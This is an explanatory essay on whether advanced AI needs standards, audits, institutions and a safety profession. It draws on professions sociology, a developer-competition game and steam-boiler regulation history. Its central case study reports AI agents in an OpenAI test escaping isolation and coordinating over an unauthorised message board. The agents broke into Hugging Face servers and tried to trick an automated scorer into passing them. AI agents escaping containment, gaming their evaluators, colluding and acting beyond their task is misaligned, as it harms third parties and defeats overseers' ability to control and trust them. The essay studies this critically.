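# Institutions, Social Conventions and a Safety Profession for Advanced AI

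## What is being claimed, and what makes an occupation a profession?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or behaviour the developers never intended. Much of this work is engineering, such as changing how a system is trained, testing it and putting controls around it. Some people in the field think engineering alone cannot make the most advanced systems safe, and that societies also need technical standards, outside checks, professional norms and social conventions, with many trained people to run them.

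Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, put this view in its strong form in November 2023, when Elon University asked experts how AI will have changed life by 2040. In his reply, which the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center published, he predicted that people will not have all the answers by then but will have "a profession with millions of people dedicated to advancing the cause", and that it will probably be the last new profession. He compared AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and cited two of their worst results: the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, when dry, overworked soil blew off Oklahoma farms, and the repeated fires on Ohio's Cuyahoga River, where industrial waste burned on the water. He wrote that AI likewise needs new technology, social institutions and social conventions, and that making it safe will be far harder than achieving environmental sustainability.

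McGregor put new technology first in that list, so he was not setting institutions against engineering. His examples show that ordinary, profitable activity can ruin land and water when nothing restrains it. Neither example shows how many people it took to stop the damage, or whether they had to form a profession. He also did not explain why this profession would be the last. He most likely meant that AI would by then take on new kinds of work before people could build occupations around them.

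The prediction is one informed opinion. *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) describes the exercise as a nonscientific canvass of 328 experts, 166 of whom answered the open question in writing. One of the five themes it draws from the answers is that societies must restructure or replace entrenched systems, so other respondents agreed with McGregor at least about institutions. The same centre published another report in April 2026, with 386 responses. According to Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026), it said that individuals cannot handle the changes alone and that governments, companies, schools and communities must make rules together. Samples of this kind show what some well-placed people believe but cannot measure how common those beliefs are.

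McGregor came to the subject through his doctoral work at Oregon State University on software that recommends when to suppress a wildfire. In a 2025 podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, he explained that users could change the value they placed on timber or clean air, and the recommended policy often changed with it. He came to think that the system would fail when other people had to put it to use, and that this handover needed far more attention than one doctorate allowed. He later started the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms that AI systems have caused, modelled on aviation and food safety records. When he wrote his prediction, he was founding director of a digital safety institute at UL Research Institutes, a post that The Org's *Sean McGregor* dates from June 2023. UL grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing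 organisation founded in 1894. He left in March 2025 and is now, according to MIT's *Sean McGregor*, co-founder and lead research engineer of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. He still runs the incident database. He therefore knows the work well, and he also has a stake in the growth of the occupation he predicted.

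### Three separate claims

The argument holds three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that AI needs new institutions. This could be true even if few people run them. For example, a law that made developers pay for the harm their systems cause might change their conduct without courts or insurers needing more staff.

Another claim is that AI needs new social conventions. For example, people could come to expect that anyone who uses a chatbot to write to a stranger will say so, and no agency would have to enforce this.

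The last is that a large safety workforce would help. That depends on how much useful work people are there to do, and on whether they could do it under existing institutions. It does not require a profession in the strict sense, since a million people could test and monitor AI systems as ordinary employees with no licence and no common code. (Studies of workforces usually count in full-time equivalents, one unit being one person's full working time, so that two half-time auditors make one.)

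McGregor's sentence about millions of people is also a forecast, while his sentence about institutions and conventions is a claim about what is needed. A safety profession could grow very large and still do little for safety, for instance if companies hired its members mainly to reassure customers.

Earlier writers also tied the safety of AI to a profession, and their proposals show how easily the separate claims get combined. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, by Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), suggests a regulated "AI Architect", who would certify a product much as a chartered civil engineer does. An employee who objects to an unethical project today has few options. An architect would be in a more secure position, because the company would need the architect's signature and the architect could lose accreditation for giving it wrongly. *The social dilemma in artificial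 intelligence development* (2021) makes a similar argument based on medicine. A developer who refuses harmful work can expect to lose the job to someone who will do it, so the refusal prevents nothing. If every developer belonged to one profession with one code, the employer would be unlikely to find a replacement.

Both schemes need an outside institution to keep the register and strike people off it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) proposes licences for developers of high-risk AI, but cautions that their employers will always constrain them, so the ethics of businesses matters as much as the ethics of individuals. McGregor takes much the same view of safety staff inside companies. In the podcast interview he said that firms have "really great immune systems" for protecting the profit motive, and that an employee who wants the company to earn less for the sake of safety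 would do better to argue for it in public policy.

### Standards, norms, conventions and institutions

Road traffic is a hazard that most people meet daily, and it contains all four of the things that the argument says AI lacks.

A technical standard is a written, agreed requirement or test method used to check a product or an organisation. A standard for cars might set the maximum distance in which the brakes must stop the car from a certain speed, and how to measure that distance. A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect one another to follow and can punish one another for breaking. Vehicle inspectors, for example, expect each other not to pass a friend's car with worn brakes, and an inspector who does so risks losing the respect of colleagues or the job.

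A social convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. A driver who switches sides alone gains nothing and will probably crash, so each country's convention tends to last. An institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules that shapes what people do, such as the licensing authority, the traffic police, the courts or compulsory insurance.

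None of these does much alone. A brake standard has no effect on worn brakes until an inspectorate makes owners bring their cars in. The inspectorate cannot watch every inspection, so it relies on the norms of the people who carry them out. No police force could guard every junction, and most drivers stop at a red light because they expect the cross traffic to move. That convention depends in large part on the authority that put up the light. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines cite research that supports this view. Garvin (1983) concluded that industries regulating themselves through standards served society best when government also oversaw them. Huising and Silbey (2011) concluded that management systems meant to secure compliance did not do so by themselves, and that individuals had to act and accept responsibility.

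The same example illustrates several other terms. A licence is legal permission that a person or firm must have to do certain work, much as a driver must have a driving licence. Certification is a statement by a recognised body that a person, product or organisation meets a standard, as when a garage certifies that a car is fit for the road. Accreditation is the formal approval of a body that audits or certifies others, such as the garage. Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, as would happen if garages depended on one large taxi firm for business and began to pass its cars too easily. Safety culture means shared habits that make people notice, report and act on hazards, as in a workshop whose mechanics report their own mistakes before a customer drives away.

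### Developers, evaluations and audits

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models get their abilities mostly from training on very large amounts of data, with few hand-written rules. Developers therefore cannot tell from the code what a model will do and have to test it.

Such a test, called an evaluation, measures what a model can do or tends to do. In McGregor's example, a tester collects questions that someone planning arson might ask, puts them to the model and counts how often it helps. The result supports only a narrow claim about arson questions, and only if the test questions resemble those that real arsonists would ask. Once developers train a model on a published set of test questions, known as a benchmark, a good score may show only that the model has learned the set. *Risk Management for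 Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Tashev and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for finding and comparing the ways in which a benchmark can go wrong.

A third-party audit is broader. An outside body examines a developer's models, practices or claims and reports a judgement. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summed up its founding principle as being that AI companies should not grade their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards. The second task presupposes that such standards exist. AVERI also wants auditors to look at the whole organisation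 (Rozenshtein and Brundage, *Scaling Laws*, 2026), because testing one model cannot show how a company makes its decisions.

Two variants have their own names. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with access like an employee's. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private or non-profit body with authority to audit AI developers.

McGregor models this on the financial audit, in which outsiders confirm that a company's accounts are accurate so that investors can rely on them. Accountants have had double-entry bookkeeping for centuries, but McGregor acknowledged in 2025 that no one had yet adequately defined "AI auditor" as a profession. By his figure, the United States has some 700,000 certified public accountants, well below the millions of people he expects to work in AI safety.

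### What sociologists mean by a profession

In everyday English, "profession" is often just a polite word for a job, and McGregor may have meant little more than that. The sociological term is narrower. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, define an occupation as a community of practitioners with similar skills who do common and fairly enduring tasks. A profession is an occupation that has gone through several stages of development and convinced others, above all the state and the public, to grant it a special status. Its members, rather than customers or employers, largely control how the work is defined, performed and judged. In practice, a profession has its own body of knowledge, controlled entry, a duty to the public and the power to discipline its members.

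Sociologists disagree about what this control is for. On the functionalist view, which goes back to Émile Durkheim, professions restrain self-interest, and barriers to entry protect the public from incompetence. Other scholars see the same barriers as a way for an occupation to raise its members' pay and standing. A third group studies professions as institutions that shape the organisations and societies around them. An exam that keeps out half the applicants may both improve safety and raise incomes, so the existence of entry rules is weak evidence of whom they benefit. Muzio and colleagues add that most of this theory is based on the history of Britain and the United States, where practitioners organised themselves. In France the state kept control of much expert work, and in China even doctors remain in effect state functionaries. An AI safety profession could likewise begin with a government's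 decision.

The best-known account of the stages comes from the American sociologist Harold Wilensky. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events:

1. People begin to do the work full time.
2. They found a training school.
3. They form a professional association.
4. The state passes a licensing law.
5. The association adopts a formal code of ethics.

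AI safety has reached some of these stages and not others. But the sequence describes how the established professions developed, and an occupation that copies the steps may still not become a profession. Wilensky attributed newer occupations' deviations from the sequence to struggles for power and status, and his main conclusion was that very few occupations would ever achieve the authority of medicine or law. In his 1980 commentary, *This Week's Citation Classic*, he recalled that leaders of professional associations kept asking him to solve the problem of how to achieve professional status, and that he resisted.

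He considered his point about knowledge his most original. If an occupation's knowledge is too general, he argued, laymen think they already have it. If it is too narrow, it is "easily programmed" and the work no longer needs an expert. An occupation is in a strong position when its knowledge falls between the two, so that practitioners need both book learning and a feel for cases that comes only from supervised practice. The knowledge used in AI safety testing could be too general or too narrow. Broad advice to be careful and transparent would not support a profession, and neither would a fixed list of tests that any technician, or another AI model, could run.

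Wilensky also had data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, which suggested that working in a large bureaucracy may weaken the ideal of service more than it threatens professional autonomy. If the same holds in AI, a developer's safety staff might stay free to choose their own methods while gradually becoming less committed to serving the public. The data are sixty years old and cover other occupations, so they are a reason to watch for the problem but don't show how large it would be in AI.

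In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott studied occupations as rivals, rather than one at a time as Wilensky had. Two years earlier, he had argued in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, an article on American and English lawyers, that control of work is central to a profession and that competition for work decides its history. He called a profession's hold over a type of problem its jurisdiction. For example, psychotherapists took over personal troubles from the clergy, while lawyers and accountants agreed on how to divide work between them.

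Abstract knowledge helps a group win these contests. A group that knows only a set of procedures can defend only those, but if it understands the principles behind them, it can also take on new problems and claim them as its own. For Abbott, this ability makes an occupation a profession. Librarians, by contrast, lost cataloguing to clerical staff once they had reduced it to written rules.

On this account, a safety profession would have to compete for its work. Computer scientists, security specialists, lawyers and accountancy firms can each make a plausible claim to some part of testing models and auditing developers, and the established groups already have the associations and licences that a newcomer lacks. Abbott's theory helps show where such contests will break out, but it is much weaker on who will win them. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review with the same title as Abbott's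 book, points out that the theory has many variables and no formula for weighing them against each other.

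## Why might good engineering not be enough?

McGregor's prediction assumes that engineers alone cannot make advanced AI safe, but he gave little argument for that. Other writers have offered four arguments. First, developers compete, and being careful slows them down. Second, they know things about their own models that outsiders do not. Third, much of the harm a model can do depends on how people use it. Fourth, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle.

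In July 2026, OpenAI's AI models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and outside investigators both published long accounts of the accident, so it can be used to test all four.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, meaning they acted on a computer by themselves, and OpenAI intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

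METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they could not do. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to beat.

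Several causes of the Hugging Face incident were technical, and better engineering could have dealt with each of them. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that complex cheating became more common as training went on. The agents rarely gave up, although no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. They also took on goals from other agents too readily. The software meant to contain them had previously unknown flaws.

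Other causes lay in how OpenAI worked. In late May an internal team saw one agent use a message board and others reach the internet. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to the same kind of test, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not realise that the agents were communicating on a large scale or why that mattered. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

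OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on a warning and who may stop or restart a run. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times story, two employees emailed executives about poor security months before the break-in. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly if the models were to come out on time.

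Almost all the evidence of organisational failure comes from OpenAI itself and from that newspaper story. METR's team spent six days at the company, and OpenAI limited the team's work to events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or its response.

The break-in was therefore more than an engineering failure, since OpenAI had a working alarm and did not use it. A well-run company could make its own rules about alarms, so the break-in alone does not show that AI needs outside institutions. The case for them depends on whether companies will make such rules voluntarily before an accident.

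### Competition between developers

The argument from competition has three premises:

1. Being careful costs a developer time and money.
2. A developer that is less careful than its rivals gains ground on them.
3. All developers would be better off if all of them were careful.

The conclusion is that they will be careless anyway, however good their engineers are, unless something changes their incentives.

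Being careful takes substantial computing power and time. OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and the company also paused some training after the breach and put its largest planned run on hold.

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Inga Strümke, Marija Slavkovik and Vince Madai describe the underlying problem as a social dilemma: society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but the drawbacks for individuals keep them from doing so. They write mainly about employees who fear for their jobs, but add that companies can face the same dilemma, since a company that took on the ethics of AI on its own might fall behind in its market.

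A game between two firms shows how this works. Each firm chooses to be careful or careless, and a higher number is better for the firm that gets it. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A is careless | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being careless. If B is careless, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for being careless. Carelessness gets A one more point whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy in game theory terms. The same is true for B, so both firms end up careless with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

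With a penalty *p* for carelessness, a careless firm gets 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 2 − *p* against a careless one. A careful firm gets 3 and 1 in the same cases, so being careful is the better choice only when *p* > 1. The penalty could be a fine, damages or the loss of a licence, and *p* is the amount a firm expects to lose. If inspectors catch only one careless firm in four, the actual penalty has to be more than 4.

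Strümke and her co-authors think a professional code for employees would remove the dilemma for companies too, while rules for companies would probably lead them to look for loopholes. In the game, however, the source of the penalty makes no difference, so a walkout that lowers a careless firm's payoff by more than 1 has the same effect as a fine of that size. Employees may also be losing some of this power, because a company that needs fewer developers has less to fear from their refusal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its own next generation.

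Amodei's essay is some evidence for the whole argument. He writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and he wants governments to make other developers match what Anthropic does. A firm in the game would want the same, since it would gladly be careful if its rival had to be careful too. But Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which the game does not predict.

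Among other simplifications, the game has only one round, while real developers compete for years. Suppose that each firm stays careful until the other is careless, then becomes careless permanently. A firm that is careless first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Even with no penalty, it does at least as well by staying careful if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, which is hard with two firms and harder with six.

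Carelessness can also hurt the careless firm. OpenAI lost research time after the break-in, and it faces a class-action lawsuit. But the payoffs include only the competing firms' gains and losses, not those of Hugging Face or the public. Even two firms that are careful by their own standards may therefore take more risk than everyone else would choose.

The break-in is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Executives who rush a test to meet a release date may be racing a rival, but a company with no rivals can also rush a test to meet a deadline.

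### What outsiders cannot see

To judge how dangerous a model is, an outsider needs information that only the developer has. The developer has reasons to keep it private, because disclosing it could delay a release or help someone sue. If so, the public cannot rely on the developer's word, and somebody with access and no stake in the answer has to check.

Hugging Face was in this position in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it knew that a system of AI agents had attacked it but not which model powered the system. The answer was in OpenAI's records, but OpenAI did not know it either. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data, and found evidence three days later that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on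 rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counts this week of ignorance among the main findings. An auditor could have found the problem during that time only by searching the records, because OpenAI's managers did not know about it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigator needs after such an incident, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, a search of the training data and the ability to run the models involved. At OpenAI, METR got about 1,300 transcripts but could not run the model that led the attack. The investigators also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less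 reason to worry about this. One reader, commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted a law forcing companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. The proposal was based on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

European law already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only.

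OpenAI announced its responsibility the day after it found the evidence, and later published a 37-page report. The case is stronger evidence that developers can be unaware of their own risks than that they hide them.

### The same model in different hands

Whether a model's output does harm often depends on how someone uses it, and the model usually lacks that information. If so, changes to the model cannot prevent all the harm, and some protections have to be outside it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

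Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for fraud or advertising. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to honest marketers, and giving it enough personal information to assess each user's intentions would create a new security risk. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and training for staff. They say safety training for models still hinders casual attackers.

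This is a good argument about misuse, but nobody misused OpenAI's models in July. No one asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the main model had no outside users. The setting still made a large difference. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. In this case engineers controlled both the model and the setting. Protection outside the model is clearly needed, then, but sometimes the developer has to provide it.

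### How much risk is acceptable?

Engineers can reduce a risk and sometimes measure it, but they can rarely remove it. Whether the remaining risk is worth the benefit is a question of values. Since many people who bear the risk of AI don't share in the profits, someone other than the developer should have a say in that decision.

Other dangerous projects have had explicit limits on risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give two examples in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance that a launch will kill its crew. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. They contrast these limits with Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent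 chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation, the low end of which is 27 times NASA's limit.

However, NASA's limit applies to one launch, and engineers can estimate the risk from what they know about the vehicle, whereas Amodei's figure is a personal guess about the whole future of a technology. The comparison shows that AI developers have no similar limit to meet, but not how far the risk from AI exceeds a safe level.

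Without an agreed way to decide what risk is acceptable, the decision can fall to whoever is on duty. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, they in effect accepted a risk on behalf of other companies, which had no say in it. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* anticipated this problem in 2021, arguing that society has no procedure for agreeing on what is ethical in AI, so developers have to judge it themselves without the training to do so. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false. OpenAI made this decision about acceptable risk alone, preferring to pause a safe activity by mistake than to let a dangerous one continue.

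It is less clear who should decide instead. Legislators have the best claim to speak for the public, but Duball reported in September 2026 that the United States Congress was at an impasse over AI (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### Safety as a permanent task

In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper expects a long series of problems. Many of his colleagues instead imagine a critical moment at which humanity either secures a safe future or fails. Casper reasons that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one group will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He thinks it will spread, because earlier technologies of this importance did, and that some of the people who then develop it will be malicious or reckless.

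Technical alignment, the work of making AI systems serve their operators' goals, does not protect against an operator with bad goals, and may make that operator more dangerous. Casper compares this with nuclear technology, where the technical problem is almost solved. Reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to, but institutions and politics still create a danger of nuclear war. He therefore wants people in AI safety to concentrate on government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters.

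The comparison works well for deliberate harm but less well for harm that nobody intended. In July, agents attacked a company that no one had told them to attack, and METR found that the agents had recognised the attack as outside their task. This makes it hard to accept Casper's claim, in the discussion below his essay, that alignment is more likely than not good enough already.

Some of Casper's readers put technical alignment first. One, who works on alignment, replied that safety requires it even if it requires other things too, and compared it with the containment of dangerous viruses. Some laboratories study such viruses without adequate containment, but the reader argued that some people should still develop better equipment while others persuade laboratories to use it. Another reader thought the institutional problem would last a few decades at most, because AI much more capable than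 people would make most coordination problems easier to solve. Casper answered that this assumes AI powerful enough for ordinary institutions to lose control, which he thinks unlikely. Even if his critic is right, institutions would have to cope for those few decades, when alignment would be least reliable.

### Can existing institutions cope?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safety depends on institutions, but they think existing ones, with some additions, can provide most of what is needed. They compare AI with electricity. Electric power made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. If AI also takes decades to change the economy, regulators will have time to adapt.

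Narayanan and Kapoor consider the competition between developers an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all cut corners on safety, and they say such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader and the more aggressive Cruise fell behind, largely because it lost its licence. In the two-firm game, Cruise's loss from carelessness was greater than 1. They concede that social media turned out differently, because the harm is hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act.

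For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its developers' wishes as speculative. They argue that a system that behaved badly in minor tasks would fail its early tests, and that its developers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important tasks.

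Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risk to come from deployment, but in July the harm happened during the test. Their argument about slow adoption hardly applies to models that do damage before release. Other facts fit their view better. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, before it knew whose they were. Most of OpenAI's remedies, such as stronger isolation, are ordinary practice in computer security.

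Their forecast is also closer to McGregor's than it first appears. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs. That could produce a very large safety workforce, spread across hospitals, banks and other employers, without a separate safety profession.

### Should development stop?

Yudkowsky and Soares think existing institutions are nowhere near good enough. They compare AI companies with American air traffic control, which handles more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident a year over the past two decades. After an accident, investigators write nearly 200 pages on what happened. In one such report, they traced an engine failure to a crack in a single fan blade and recorded that the blade had been through 32,636 cycles.

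Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot do the same because they do not know in any detail how their models work. Aviation engineers could also learn from crashes, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity will get only one real attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They conclude that "no one is in a position to do this safely", however careful the engineering, and their book calls for development to stop.

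METR's 91-page investigation, published about six weeks after the break-in, shows that something like an accident report is now possible for AI. It also supports part of their complaint. The investigators could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

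Amodei instead proposes slowing down. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He argues that not building the technology at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that two years is far too short for a field at this stage. If they are right, a safety profession could not make superintelligence safe any time soon. But a halt would also need institutions, to verify that companies and governments had stopped.

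### Can the industry police itself?

President Trump prefers to leave safety to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord with the White House. Duball describes its main elements as stronger internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

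There are real arguments for this approach. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. He also said that the United States is far ahead and must not stifle the technology, and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. Others on his side worry about capture. *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article relaying an account from the magazine Wired, reports that officials had sketched a body like the one through which American brokers regulate themselves, but the White House shelved it after several technology executives telephoned Trump to object. The article adds that fear of capture also makes supporters of rapid AI development wary of independent auditors. This fear is reasonable, since auditors influenced by the largest AI companies could burden smaller rivals and do little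 for safety, but it applies at least as much to an industry that polices itself.

Critics doubt that promises are enough. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, who leave the public to bear the consequences. The two-firm game partly supports his view, because a firm still scores one point more by being careless if breaking its promise carries no penalty. Bad publicity could offset that advantage if outsiders knew which company had broken its promise, and independent audits might show them if the results were published. The White House has set a poor example. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

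## How did earlier professions make dangerous technologies safer?

Steam boilers, aircraft, nuclear reactors and anaesthetics are all much safer than they once were. Inspectors, investigators or professional bodies helped in each case, but engineers were improving the equipment in the same years, so it is often hard to tell how much the institutions contributed. Boilers offer some of the best evidence, because governments tried different rules for the same hazard.

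### Steam boilers

A steam boiler explodes if its shell gives way under pressure. James Watt kept his engines at low pressure because he thought anything higher was too dangerous, but his patent expired in 1800 and other engineers soon built high-pressure ones. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, writes that engineers added valves to release excess steam and lead plugs that would melt if the boiler overheated (reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She writes that explosions kept increasing because nobody yet understood what happened inside a boiler and owners could get more work from an engine by overriding the safety devices. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, writes that users often put bricks on the valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew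 of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people on American waters between 1816 and 1848. Some politicians still preferred to trust the owners. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one safety bill, said that nearly all owners were men of the highest integrity, and that whenever he boarded a steamboat he asked whether the machinery was in good order.

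Congress passed a weak law in 1838, after an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people. The law set no criteria for passing a boiler, and an inspector's only income was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. An 1852 law made the government pay inspectors instead. It required them to test passenger boats' boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. Inspectors could also order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots.

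Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, measured boiler explosions on western rivers per person-mile travelled. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate fell well below what the earlier trend predicted. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, against a predicted 0.0095. By 1860 the actual rate was about the same, but the predicted rate had dropped to 0.0037, because boats had been getting safer for decades without effective regulation. The rate had already fallen by about three-quarters between 1835 and 1851.

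A new pump may explain part of the sudden drop. It fed water to the boilers while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened, and many owners fitted it just before 1852. The two laws also differed in several ways, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the inspectors' pay, their powers or the pressure test mattered most. Langlois and colleagues favour the test. Even so, the contrast is good evidence that inspection can work, and that inspectors who depend on the owner's fee and have no standard to apply may achieve nothing.

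Britain left factory boilers to private inspectors. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers formed an association to inspect members' boilers and give advice. They did so partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies began entering the business in 1859. Insurers could not shut down a dangerous boiler, only decline to renew its policy, and some owners then kept running theirs uninsured. By 1870 fewer than 20,000 of Britain's boilers were independently inspected, out of at least 100,000. Parliament's main response, in 1882, was to provide for official inquiries into explosions. It did not require boilers to be inspected or the people who tended them to be licensed.

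Yet British deaths fell from about 1870, even as the number of boilers grew. Bartrip lists stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection, improved medical care and an 1880 law on employers' liability as possible causes, but does not claim to separate their effects. Leveson gives more credit to enforced standards, and notes that explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905, compared with 383 in the United States. But if inspection was still voluntary and most owners had gone without it, better materials and construction probably explain much of the improvement.

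American factories also relied on insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, when most people dismissed explosions as acts of God, according to its present owner, Munich Re. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported in 1869 that the company insured a boiler only after an inspector had examined it and the owner had put it in good repair. Its inspectors then returned regularly. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written about 1916, explains that inspection took about half of all premiums in the trade. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous.

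An insurer had good reason to inspect boilers carefully, because it paid if one exploded. But it could protect only those who bought a policy. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that the company recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths across the country in 1880, 14 years after it opened.

Inspection could also miss hidden defects. On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. The Hartford company had passed the boiler less than three months earlier. Its report, which a railway forum reprinted as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), blamed a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. The company had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, but state inspectors also told the inquest that it was. If inspectors could not find such cracks, the remedy was a rule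 about how to build boilers.

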